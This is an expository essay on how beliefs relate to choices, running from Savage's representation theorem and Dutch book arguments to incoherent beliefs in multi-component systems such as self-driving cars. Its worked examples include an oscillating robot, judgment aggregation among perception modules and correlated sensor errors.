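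In 1954, Leonard Savage started with an agent's preferences between acts and derived a probability from them. An agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry seems to think rain more likely, however much it values the prize. Savage placed several conditions on preferences, including transitivity and independence. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Independence means that an agent comparing two acts ignores states in which both have the same outcome.

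Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the whole list, exactly one probability function can be combined with a utility function so that ranking all acts by expected utility matches the agent's own ranking. The utility function is also unique, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Philosophers call results of this kind representation theorems.

If the probability in Savage's theorem were always the agent's actual belief, belief and choice would be less separate than they seemed. An agent could still believe things against its evidence, because the theorem doesn't require probabilities to fit the evidence. But any agent with consistent preferences would have coherent beliefs, so incoherent beliefs would always show up in an agent's choices.

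Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, objects that the theorem leads to probabilities only if one assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Without that assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the probability rules. A change of scale shows how this can happen. Take an agent with a probability of 0.7 for rain, and replace every probability p with

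b = 9p + 1

The new degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. Rain gets 7.3 and dry weather gets 3.7, which add up to 11, although certainty is only 10. Now let the agent rank acts by a different rule, where u(s) is the utility of the act in state s:

V = Σ b(s) × u(s) − Σ u(s)

The subtraction cancels the 1 that the new scale adds to each state, so V is always nine times the expected utility. The original bets, with C at 4, come out as follows:

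| Bet | Expected utility with p | V with b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 63 |
| B | 3 | 27 |
| C | 4 | 36 |

An observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot tell whether the agent has coherent beliefs and maximises expected utility or has the other beliefs and maximises V.

The two descriptions may be of the same mind in different units, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a later paper that expands on Zynda's example, is about when two such representations are different psychological models and when they are only notational variants. It is hard to rule out that Zynda's two are notational variants, because the new numbers preserve every judgement of which events are more likely, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 recovers the probabilities. So the example does little to show that an agent with seriously muddled beliefs could have consistent preferences.

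An example from Meacham and Weisberg is harder to dismiss. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the degrees of belief and utilities of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which Meacham and Weisberg understand as dispositions to act, do not change. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan will put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences satisfy the same conditions as before, the theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities. Holmes no longer chooses what is best by his own beliefs and goals, but we cannot tell this from his preferences. Nor can a change of units convert Moriarty's degrees of belief and utilities into Holmes's old ones.

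A defender of the theorem could reply that such a mind is impossible, because beliefs and desires necessarily shape preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra assumption about psychology, and that it is implausible as a factual claim about people. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. Many will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to save the same $10 on a $2,295 computer. The defender could instead claim that people with fully consistent preferences would have the beliefs that the theorem gives them, but such people are so unlike us that there is no evidence either way.

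One could also define an agent's beliefs and utilities as whatever the theorem yields. Then every agent that has beliefs and utilities maximises expected utility by definition, so advising anyone to do so makes no sense. Holmes could not have gone wrong, because Moriarty's outlook would not count as his.

Despite these arguments, choices can be evidence of belief. Someone who bets heavily on rain probably expects rain. But that inference needs a premise about how the person chooses, which Savage's theorem does not provide. Consistent preferences alone therefore do not establish that an agent's beliefs are coherent or that its choices follow from them.

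### Telling a bad belief from a bad choice

Suppose an observer knows that Ego wants to make the turn and avoid collisions, and sees Ego turn in front of every slow car and drive straight on past every hasty one. Something has gone wrong, but Ego could have false beliefs and choose well, or true beliefs and choose badly. In the table, a reversed belief means that Ego mistakes slow cars for hasty ones and vice versa, and a reversed choice means that Ego does the opposite of what would be best if its belief were true.

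| Ego's belief | Ego's choice given the belief | If Other is slow | If Other is hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Best | Drives on | Turns |
| Reversed | Best | Turns | Drives on |
| Correct | Reversed | Turns | Drives on |
| Reversed | Reversed | Drives on | Turns |

The four combinations produce only two patterns of behaviour. Watching more cars at this junction would not help the observer, because the two combinations that produce collisions behave identically in every case. Good driving is also ambiguous, because a car with a working sensor drives exactly like the car with the swapped colours and the engineer's corrective rule.

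An observer who does not know the agent's goals either has an even harder task. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied programs that try to work out what people want from what they do. They describe behaviour as a policy π, which assigns an action to each situation, and goals as a reward function R, which scores actions in situations. A planner p turns the reward function into the policy:

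p(R) = π

The planner covers everything between goals and behaviour, so it includes false beliefs as well as bad choices. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. They do this in one step, by choosing the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. They assume the observer already knows the entire policy, so the observer can learn nothing more by watching.

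That planner is an odd explanation of anyone's behaviour, and one might hope to reject such explanations as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, three odd explanations are among the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces π.
- The agent gets a reward in every situation for doing what π prescribes, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
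- The agent gets a penalty in every situation for doing what π prescribes, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

None of these explanations needs much more than a description of π itself. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with the opposite goals and a planner that works against those goals. For example, a careful driver could be someone who wants to crash and always does what is least likely to cause a crash.

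Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be more complex than the odd ones, because it would have to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results about simplicity depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

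Simplicity therefore does not remove the ambiguity, and an observer has to assume something about the agent's goals or its planner that behaviour alone cannot confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people share such assumptions, since they routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Researchers who build programs of this kind often assume that people choose the best action apart from random errors. This assumption works badly when errors are systematic. If Ego's sensor is broken, an observer who makes this assumption and believes Ego sees colours correctly would conclude that Ego likes to hit slow cars.

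Engineers can inspect the belief stored in the car, and experimenters can ask people what they believe, but economists can often observe only choices. Under the theory of revealed preference, which Armstrong and Mindermann trace to a 1948 paper by Paul Samuelson, economists assume that people choose rationally and use their choices to infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but warn that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal may not have wanted to fail.

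Under uncertainty, economists also need an assumption about beliefs. A common one is rational expectations, which means that people use the same probabilities as the economist's model. Suppose that it rains on seven days out of ten and that someone takes bet C at a payoff of 6. With accurate beliefs, A would be worth 7 to her, so under rational expectations she has either chosen badly or values the payoffs differently from what the table shows. Rational expectations rule out another possible explanation, which is that she thinks the probability of rain is about one half and has chosen well given that belief.

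## What incoherent or unstable beliefs cost an agent that chooses well

An agent can always choose the best option by its own beliefs and still be certain to lose money. Suppose its credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6 and its credence in dry weather is also 0.6. It will then pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent spends 1.20 and gets back 1. A set of bets like this, each acceptable by the agent's own beliefs but together certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book. Too little confidence also leads to a certain loss, because an agent with a credence of 0.4 in each outcome will sell both tickets for 0.80 in total and have to pay out 1.

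Incoherence is harder to notice when it involves more than two beliefs. Someone might give "warm" a credence of 0.8, "rainy" 0.7 and "warm and rainy" 0.4. Any two of these are coherent together, but all three are not. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* is about measuring such failures, and *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives the condition that these credences break:

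P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) ≤ 1

Here the left side is 1.1. If this person buys the "warm" and "rainy" tickets and sells a "warm and rainy" ticket, all at prices that match their credences, they pay a net 1.10. The tickets then bring in 1 if the day is warm, rainy or both, and nothing otherwise.

By the Dutch book theorem, a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for any agent whose betting prices break the probability rules. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in a 1926 essay. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if an agent's prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices loses for certain. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that the case for coherence needs both theorems, because if coherent agents also faced a sure loss, avoiding one would be no reason to become coherent.

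### Refusing the bets

An incoherent agent can avoid the loss by refusing to bet or by staying away from bookmakers. Hájek compares the danger to that of dying painfully in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face it, but they should consider how likely it is before they cancel the trip. The agent could also gain 0.20 for certain if the bookmaker bought the two weather tickets from the agent at 0.60 each instead of selling them.

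The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes Hájek's answer to the point about generous bookmakers, which is that agents should accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent agent will then also take a sure gain when offered one, such as the chance to buy both weather tickets at 0.45 each. So incoherence exposes an agent to sure losses without giving it any special access to sure gains.

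Some defenders of the argument reply to the refusal objection by imagining an agent that has to bet. It must announce its prices, and an opponent then decides which tickets the agent buys or sells and how many. Real agents sometimes face a similar situation. Rakow notes that a car that cannot find out whether the road ahead is slippery still has to keep driving, because it cannot stop instantly. But no opponent is trying to exploit the car's beliefs. Even an agent that has to bet may do best to announce prices that differ from its credences. Suppose it knows that a complicated formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable, but a price of 0.5 guarantees a loss to an opponent who knows the answer, while a price of 0 or 1 might be exactly right.

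A further difficulty is that the argument assumes bets acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together, which can fail when they are paid in money. A man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but not both, since he would then risk having to walk home. Paying the bets in utility instead removes this problem, but one still has to argue that an agent committed to a sure loss is irrational.

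Ramsey's essay suggests a reading of the argument that does not depend on bookmakers. He wrote that the choices of someone with incoherent degrees of belief "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". For example, given her utilities, the driver on the country road should brake if the probability of a tree is above 0.05. Suppose her credence is 0.04 in a tree and 0.90 in a clear road. She drives on if she asks herself how likely a tree is, but brakes if she asks how likely the road is to be clear, because she then finds a 0.10 chance that it isn't. Her choice depends on which question she asks, even though nobody has offered her a bet.

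This is a problem for choice rationality itself, because her beliefs support driving on by one calculation and braking by the other. We can still say what a rational choice would be when incoherent credences don't affect how the options rank, but we can't near a threshold like 0.05, where they do.

The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this kind of defect divided-mind inconsistency, because the agent evaluates the same option in two ways. Not all incoherence is like this. Someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof may be less than certain of it. That breaks the probability rules if they demand certainty in every necessary truth, but she need not evaluate anything in two ways. David Christensen argues that if "Bayesian Thought Police" tortured everyone with incoherent credences, coherence would be prudent, but that would not make incoherence a mistake in anyone's beliefs.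 He also doubts that the basic problem with someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" lies in her preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the Dutch book argument reveals a defect in how an agent evaluates its options, provided that its credences guide its evaluations in the standard way. That is a large assumption about people in general, but it is true by definition for an agent that maximises expected utility by its own credences, so the argument is strongest for the kind of agent that chooses well. The choice rule matters as much as the credences. Zynda's agent has degrees of belief that run from 1 to 10, yet it never accepts a Dutch book, because its unusual rule for ranking options exactly compensates for the unusual scale.

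### Degrees of incoherence

An agent with credences of 0.51 in rain and 0.50 in dry weather is incoherent, but much less so than one with 0.9 in each. The size of the sure loss cannot measure the difference, because an opponent can double any loss by doubling the bets. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) therefore divide the sure loss by the size of the bets and take the highest ratio an opponent can achieve by varying the stakes.

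They consider three ways to measure the size of a single bet: its stake, the most the agent can lose on it, and the most the opponent can lose on it. To get the size of a set of bets, they either add up the individual sizes or take the largest. For the agent with 0.6 in both rain and dry weather, the opponent does best with equal stakes. With stakes of 1, the sure loss is 0.20, and the definitions give these rates:

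| Size of a bet | Loss divided by the sum | Loss divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.20 / 2 = 0.10 | 0.20 / 1 = 0.20 |
| Most the agent can lose | 0.20 / 1.20 ≈ 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 0.33 |
| Most the opponent can lose | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 |

If one stake is at least 1.5 times the other, the loss is no longer certain. At exactly 1.5 times, the agent breaks even when the larger bet wins.

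The choice of measure can affect which of two agents counts as more incoherent. Suppose one agent is 99% sure of a logical truth and another is only 50% sure. The first would sell a ticket on it for 0.99 and the second for 0.50. Each would have to pay out 1, so they would lose 0.01 and 0.50. In both cases, the sure loss is also the most the agent can lose on the bet, so dividing by that amount gives both a rate of 1. Dividing by the stake gives 0.01 and 0.50, which seems more sensible. Schervish and colleagues discuss a similar case and find that measures based on the stake have better mathematical properties overall, though they still use all six measures.

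De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, limit every stake to 1 and measure incoherence by the largest sure loss that remains possible. This loss equals the smallest total change that would make the agent's credences coherent. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 can lose 0.20, and it can become coherent by lowering both credences by 0.1 or either one by 0.2. An agent that cannot become fully coherent therefore still benefits from getting closer, because this reduces the loss that a bookmaker could force on it.

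An agent can also be incoherent without stating a credence. Schervish and colleagues apply their measure to a statistician testing whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1. His measurements have a random error, and he loses 1 if he gives either wrong answer. He always uses the best test that wrongly rejects 0 in 5% of cases, however precise his instrument is. With a standard error of 1, he prefers this test to the corresponding 10% test, which makes sense only if the probability of 0 is at least 0.72. With a standard error of 2, he prefers it to the 1% test, which makes sense only if that probability is at most 0.70.

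Each preference is reasonable separately, but no probability supports both. Someone who trades with him on both can guarantee him a loss of about 0.024 of the sum of his possible losses. The best choice of trades raises this ratio to about 0.083. Many people follow rules like his without ever dealing with a bookmaker, and the ratio gives some idea of how far such a rule is from one that a single set of beliefs could justify.

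None of these figures measures how much incoherence harms an agent in ordinary life, where nobody chooses the stakes to exploit it. The philosopher Levinstein describes a more general method, which evaluates a credence by averaging the results of the decisions an agent might base on it. The result depends heavily on which decisions the agent is likely to face. The driver's two estimates of the danger, 0.04 and 0.10, lead to different actions only when the threshold for braking lies between them. If a crash were so much worse that she should brake at any probability above 0.01, her incoherence would make no difference.

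### Planning to change one's mind

An agent whose credences are coherent at every moment can still lose for certain because of how they change. Suppose that a weather forecast is due tonight. The agent's credence that it will predict rain is 0.5, and its credence in rain given such a forecast is 0.8. Conditionalization would require it to move to 0.8 if the forecast predicts rain, but it plans to move to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows the plan offers three transactions:

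1. Before the forecast, the agent buys a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if it rains. If the forecast does not predict rain, the bookmaker refunds the price.
2. Also before the forecast, it pays 0.05 for a ticket that pays 0.10 if the forecast predicts rain.
3. If the forecast does predict rain, the bookmaker offers 0.60 for the ticket on rain, and the agent sells.

| | Forecast predicts rain | It does not |
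|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain | −0.80 + 0.60 = −0.20 | 0 |
| Ticket on the forecast | −0.05 + 0.10 = +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.15 | −0.05 |

The agent loses in both cases, even though every price is fair by the credences it has at the time. Tomorrow's weather does not affect the loss, because by then the agent has already sold the ticket on rain or got its money back. If the bookmaker doubles the ticket on the forecast, the agent loses 0.10 in both cases, which is the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 multiplied by the probability of the forecast. If the agent planned to move to a credence above 0.8 instead, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of every transaction.

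David Lewis devised this argument for conditionalization, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973, with credit to Lewis. It assumes that the agent will learn exactly one of a fixed set of alternatives, here that the forecast predicts rain or that it doesn't.

Bas van Fraassen objected that the argument works only against an agent with a fixed plan to depart from conditionalization. If an agent without a plan happens to move to 0.9 after a forecast of rain, it sells the ticket on rain for 0.90, and the same transactions earn it 0.15. De Bona and Staffel likewise note that a bookmaker has no strategy that guarantees a loss for an agent whose plan he doesn't know, or for one that plans to conditionalize and then fails to. Hájek replies that a bookmaker might make the right bets by accident. But the loss would then depend on luck about how the agent's beliefs will change, and its initial beliefs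 alone would not guarantee it.

This limitation matters less for a machine than for a person. If an engineer gave a system a belief formation function like those in Rakow's model, except that it returned credences, the system's response to a forecast would be fixed in advance. Anyone with the design documents could then work out the bets.

An agent that knows its own plan could also foresee the loss. If it knows that it will sell the ticket on rain for 0.60, it has good reason not to pay 0.80 for it. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher defended versions of this reply. Brian Skyrms answered that the bookmaker can arrange the bets so that the agent loses anyway. Maher replied that accepting a sure loss is irrational only if the agent had another option that was sure to turn out better.

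Christensen asks why one person's credences at different times should agree any more than a husband's and wife's should. If a couple's credences differ, a bookmaker who bets with both can be certain of winning money from them as a couple, but this does not make either of them irrational. The comparison is persuasive for someone who simply changes her mind, but weaker for someone with a plan, because she already intends to respond to the forecast in a way that conflicts with what she now believes about its significance.

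Some agents should not trust their future beliefs. Christensen imagines someone who has just taken a drug that will convince him in an hour that he can fly, with no other effect. That future belief obviously gives him no reason to think now that he will be able to fly. Yet a bookmaker can offer a series of bets over time that guarantees a loss to anyone whose present credences do not defer to the ones they expect to have later. If the drug case is right, being open to such a loss does not always indicate a mistake. The betting argument supports the narrower conclusion that an agent should not commit in advance to a learning rule that conflicts with its conditional credences.

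Even when no rule can make an agent's starting credences coherent, a bad plan for learning can increase its possible loss. De Bona and Staffel compare Jane and Clara, who both have a credence of 0.9 in B but only 0.4 in "A and B" and 0.4 in "B and not A". The last two should add up to 0.9, so with stakes of at most 1 a bookmaker can win 0.10 from either woman. Jane plans to give A a credence of 0.5 on learning B, which leaves her possible loss at 0.10. Clara plans to give it 0.3, which raises hers to 0.23. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would have kept it at 0.10.

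### The robot that never arrives

Rakow's systems have no credences and don't offer bets, but they can still switch from one certainty to its opposite without new evidence. Such switches can cause large losses even without a bookmaker.

A hypothetical robot starts at position 0 on a straight track. Its charging station is fixed at either −3 or +3. The robot wants to reach the station in as few moves as possible, but recognises it only on arrival. After every move, the robot switches its belief about which side the station is on, even though it has observed nothing relevant.

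| Move | Starts at | Believes the station is at | Moves | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +3 | Right | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | Left | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 | Right | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | Left | 0 |

The robot goes back and forth for ever. Had it kept its first belief, it would have reached the station in three moves if the belief was true. If the belief was false, the robot would have found nothing at +3, turned round and arrived after nine moves. Even a belief that stayed false until the robot reached the wrong place would have been better than one that is true half the time.

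The robot fails because each switch between beliefs changes its best move and cancels the progress it has just made. Every move was the best one given the robot's belief at the time, and each belief was consistent. Adding "the station does not move" to the knowledge base would not help, since both beliefs describe a station that stays where it is. Of the conditions in Rakow's model, only the success condition rules out this way of forming beliefs. Changes of belief are not harmful in themselves. Ego misjudged Other's colour from a distance and corrected itself in time.

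The robot would have done better if it had been less certain. Suppose it has reached +1, has a credence of q that the station is on the left, and will search whichever side it chooses to the end. If it continues right, it needs two more moves if the station is on the right and eight if it is on the left, or 2 + 6q on average. If it turns back, it needs four moves if the station is on the left and ten if it is on the right, or 10 − 6q on average. Turning back is better only if q is above 2/3. At +2, the threshold is 5/6.

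A robot whose credence in "left" swings between 0.4 and 0.6 will therefore turn right at the start and keep going, because a credence of 0.6 is not enough to make it turn back once it has set off. If its credence swings between 0.1 and 0.9, it oscillates as before. The distance already covered gives an agent with moderate credences enough reason to continue, but it does not stop an agent that swings between near-certainties from turning back.

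Something similar is true without credences. If the robot at +1 thinks both sides possible and compares worst cases, it will continue to the right, which takes at most eight moves to reach the station, while turning back could take up to ten. Engineers who make a system's beliefs more definite, so that it always has a clear best action, may therefore make it less reliable if those beliefs then fluctuate.

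### Commitment to a plan

The robot could also avoid reconsidering its plan after every move. Rakow describes belief-desire-intention agents, a family of artificial agents that can do this. They have beliefs about the world, desires about what to achieve, and intentions, which represent the course of action they have currently chosen. This lets them balance time spent deliberating against commitment to what they have already decided. If the robot forms the intention to go to +3 and look there, it arrives after three or nine moves, however often its belief flips on the way.

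Commitment adds moves when the new belief is correct. Suppose the robot's belief changes from right to left at +1 and then stays the same until the robot reaches the end of the track. The table shows the total number of moves, including the one already made.

| | Station is on the left, as it now believes | Station is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Turns back | 5 | 11 |
| Keeps to the plan | 9 | 3 |

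Keeping to the plan takes four extra moves if the new belief is true and saves eight if it is false. It saves moves on average if fewer than two thirds of such beliefs are true, the same threshold as before. An engineer who knows how often the robot's revisions are correct can therefore decide how stubborn to make it, even if the robot has no credences.

A car may face much worse consequences than a few extra moves. If Ego had been committed to the plan it made when it mistook the slow car for a hasty one, it would have steered into that car. Rakow also mentions a vehicle that unexpectedly slips off the road and must replan at once to protect its most important goals.

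In her model, the system deliberates afresh in every state and need not continue what it has begun. She chose this because she wanted to know whether any way of forming beliefs would lead to success, and requiring commitment would have excluded some. As a result, the robot can fail even when its beliefs are stable. Suppose it is always sure, correctly, that the station is at +3, and its only goal is to get there at some time. Moving left is then also a best action, because a strategy that starts with it can still succeed later. The same is true after every move, so the robot could wander forever while holding a true belief and choosing a best action at every step. A time limit among its goals would prevent this, and so would commitment to one of the successful strategies.

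Rakow leaves commitment to future work but sketches how it could be added. The action a system chooses belongs to one or more strategies that it believes are best, and these strategies can count as its current intention. A commitment condition could then require at least some of the strategies that were best under the previous belief to remain best under the new one.

The effect of such a condition depends on the agent's goals. Suppose a strategy is a fixed sequence of moves. If the robot has no time limit, "go to +3, then to −3" succeeds whichever side it believes in. Its belief could flip at every move without violating the condition, and if it stuck to this sequence it would arrive within nine moves. If the robot must take the shortest route, no sequence is best under both beliefs, so the condition would forbid the flip. But the condition would also forbid Ego's correction from "hasty"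 to "slow", since the plan to turn is no longer best once Ego knows that the other car is slow. Rakow suggests that engineers could specify when a system has to be committed, and they would have to release Ego from its commitment before it reaches the junction.

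## Why a system of different components may lack coherent beliefs

No engineer would design a robot that reverses its belief after every move, like the one that never reached its charging station. But a system can have unstable or contradictory beliefs without anyone intending it, because its beliefs usually come from several components. In a self-driving car, one program may recognise objects in camera images, another may track how they move, and a stored map may supply the lane positions. The combined belief can make no sense even when each component does its job well.

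### Rakow's argument

Rakow relies on this possibility to justify leaving belief formation unrestricted. Her argument has two stated premises and one that she leaves unstated, which comes last here:

1. Several components may jointly determine what a system believes.
2. There may be nothing in the system that ensures that the resulting belief is rational.
3. A model that is meant to cover such systems should not assume something that they may lack.

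It follows that the model should not assume rational belief formation.

The premises are weak because they contain the word "may". Rakow does not claim that existing cars have incoherent beliefs, and she gives no measurements of how often components conflict. The conclusion is also modest, since it concerns what a model should assume, not how engineers should build cars. Someone who thinks every car needs a module to check its beliefs for contradictions can accept the argument, because the model also covers cars with such a module.

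In 2022, Rakow presented the argument as a contrast with research on belief revision, which studies how to restore consistency when new information contradicts old beliefs, for instance by changing as little as possible. Suppose a car believes that an object is a pedestrian and therefore that it may step into the road, then learns that the object is a signpost. A program with access to all the car's beliefs could give up these two and keep the rest. But if one component classifies objects and another predicts their paths, the classifier can correct the label while the predictor keeps the old path. Neither component can apply the principle of minimal change to the whole set of beliefs.

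Rakow's footnote leaves open what "rational" should mean for such beliefs. The word has at least two possible meanings here. It could mean that each component responds well to its own inputs, or that the combined belief is coherent, fits the evidence and changes reasonably. The combined belief may not be rational in the second sense even if every component is rational in the first.

Her belief formation function maps the observed history and the knowledge base directly to a belief, without representing the steps in between. Because the model has no components, it does not explain how combining components goes wrong. Research on group decisions and on connected reasoning systems describes this in more detail.

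### Majority verdicts that cannot all be true

Suppose a car has three perception modules that each answer three questions about the same object: whether it is a person, whether it is entering the lane, and whether it is a person entering the lane. The car adopts the majority answer to each question.

| | Person | Entering the lane | Person entering the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
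| Module 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Module 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each module's answers are coherent, but the majority verdicts are that the object is a person, that it is entering the lane, and that it is not a person entering the lane. These verdicts cannot all be true, so at least one is wrong, however reliable the modules are.

Because of the contradiction, the car drives on if its planner uses the answer to the third question but brakes if the planner combines the answers to the first two. The driver who estimated the danger of a fallen tree in two ways likewise got two different results.

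List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, discuss the same pattern in a court. Three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. One judge accepts both conditions, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that there was a breach. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority rejects liability.

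Sometimes no one accepts the conclusion. In another of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each condition.

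The votes can take place at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When its members vote in September on whether to cut other spending, the earlier decisions limit which answers make sense. A car that classifies an object from one image and estimates its movement from later ones has a similar problem, because the classification limits which estimates make sense.

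One might hope that a better voting rule would avoid these contradictions. List and Pettit prove that a large class of rules cannot. They consider a group of at least two members who judge at least two basic statements, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. A set of judgments is complete if, for every statement under consideration, it contains either the statement or its negation. It is consistent if it never contains both. It is deductively closed if it also contains every statement under consideration that follows from the ones it contains. List and Pettit place three conditions on the rule:

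- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgments, provided that each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members exchange their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: the verdict on a statement depends only on the members' judgments of that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.

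No rule that meets these conditions always produces a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of collective judgments. Deductive closure is needed because consistency here only rules out accepting both a proposition and its direct negation. The judgments "person", "entering the lane" and "not a person entering the lane" therefore count as consistent. The contradiction becomes explicit only when one infers "a person entering the lane" from the first two.

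The answers in the table are enough to prove the theorem for three members. Under anonymity and systematicity, the verdict on a statement depends only on how many members accept it, and the same number must lead to the same verdict on every statement. "Person", "entering the lane" and "not a person entering the lane" each have two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three.

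If the rule accepts them, deductive closure requires it to accept "person entering the lane" too, so it accepts both a statement and its negation. If the rule rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "person entering the lane", because it has rejected the negation. But that statement implies "person", which the rule has already rejected.

The proof extends to any larger odd number of modules by adding pairs in which one module answers yes to both basic questions and the other answers no to both. The three statements still have equal support. If half the modules in an even-numbered group answer yes to both questions and the other half answer no to both, "Person entering the lane" and its negation are tied, so the rule must accept both or reject both.

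The theorem is less restrictive for a car than for a court. List and Pettit find anonymity compelling for a group of people, since it should not matter who holds an opinion. Fairness does not require treating sensors equally, and an engineer may have good reason to trust one more than another. List and Pettit also call systematicity demanding. A car may also be able to do without completeness. If it accepted only what all three modules accept, it would leave all three questions in the table open and would not contradict itself.

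The theorem shows that a system can be incoherent even when every component is coherent and the rule for combining their judgments looks fair. It does not show that a system made of components must be incoherent. It applies only to yes-or-no judgments, since List and Pettit set degrees of belief aside.

### Components that wait for each other

In the voting example, each module answers without access to the others' answers. But components often use each other's results, which can prevent them from reaching any stable joint belief.

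Imagine a car that drives past shop windows. Its person detector reports a person whenever it finds a human shape, unless the car's reflection filter has marked the shape as a reflection. The filter checks the detector's reports. If the detector reports a person behind a known window, the filter marks a reflection, and if there is no report, it marks nothing. Both rules are reasonable, but together they leave no stable state when the car passes a window with a human shape in it:

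| Filter marks a reflection | Detector reports a person | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The detector must report a person |
| No | Yes | The filter must mark a reflection |
| Yes | Yes | The detector must withdraw its report |
| Yes | No | The filter must withdraw its mark |

Each change leads to the next row, and the last change leads back to the first row. The car alternates between believing there is a person and believing there isn't, even if the image never changes.

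In *Equilibria in Heterogeneous Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems*, Brewka and Eiter (2007) developed a general framework for connected reasoners of this kind. A multi-context system consists of several components, called contexts, which may each use a different logic, and bridge rules that carry information between them. These rules can be nonmonotonic, meaning additional information can make a component withdraw a conclusion, as when the detector withdraws its report because of the filter.

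An equilibrium assigns a set of beliefs to every component. Each set must be acceptable to its component, given the component's own information and whatever the bridge rules supply on the basis of the other components' beliefs. In the shop window example, no row of the table is an equilibrium. In general, write a for a statement that component 1 can accept and b for one that component 2 can accept. The number of equilibria depends on how the two rules are connected:

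| Component 1 accepts a | Component 2 accepts b | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| If component 2 accepts b | Unless component 1 accepts a | None |
| Unless component 2 accepts b | Unless component 1 accepts a | Only a, or only b |
| If component 2 accepts b | If component 1 accepts a | Neither, or both |

If each of two components accepts its statement unless the other has accepted the competing one, the result can depend on which finishes first. If each accepts its statement because the other accepts its own, both can keep accepting them without any supporting observation. In both cases the joint state is stable but may have little to do with the evidence.

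In *Inconsistency Management in Reactive Multi-context Systems*, Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues study systems that receive continuous streams of input, such as cars. Such a system needs a stream of equilibria over time, and they call the absence of such a stream a global inconsistency. "Global" describes the shop window case well, because the detector and the filter are each internally consistent.

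Rakow's model can represent the alternating car. The observed history grows with every step, even when the readings stay the same, so the belief formation function can return "person" after one step and "no person" after the next. Her example of a system that takes an object for a house and then for a tree has the same form.

Beliefs that depend on which component finishes first are harder to represent. If a small delay inside the computer decides between two equilibria, identical readings can lead to different beliefs, but a function gives only one output for each input. The model can include this case only if the system's observations include the delay. Rakow's belief formation function therefore excludes one way real components might determine a system's beliefs, even though it seems to place no limits on how those beliefs are formed.

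### Counting the same evidence twice

Components can also combine into a bad belief because they share a source. Suppose two trackers estimate the distance to the car ahead. Each tracker's error has a variance of 4 square metres, so its standard deviation is 2 metres, and both trackers report this correctly. Another program averages their estimates. If c is the covariance of the two errors, a measure of how much they vary together, the variance of the average is

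(4 + 4 + 2c) / 4 = 2 + c/2

If the errors are independent, c is 0 and the variance falls to 2, because the errors partly cancel. But if both trackers process the same radar data in the same way, they make identical errors. Then c is 4, and the average is as uncertain as each estimate alone. A program that assumes independence reports a variance of 2 when the true value is 4.

The mistake matters if the car uses the reported variance to decide how much distance to keep. Suppose it allows for the other car being up to 3 metres closer than estimated. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the reported variance implies a 1.7% chance that this allowance is too small, but the true chance is 6.7%.

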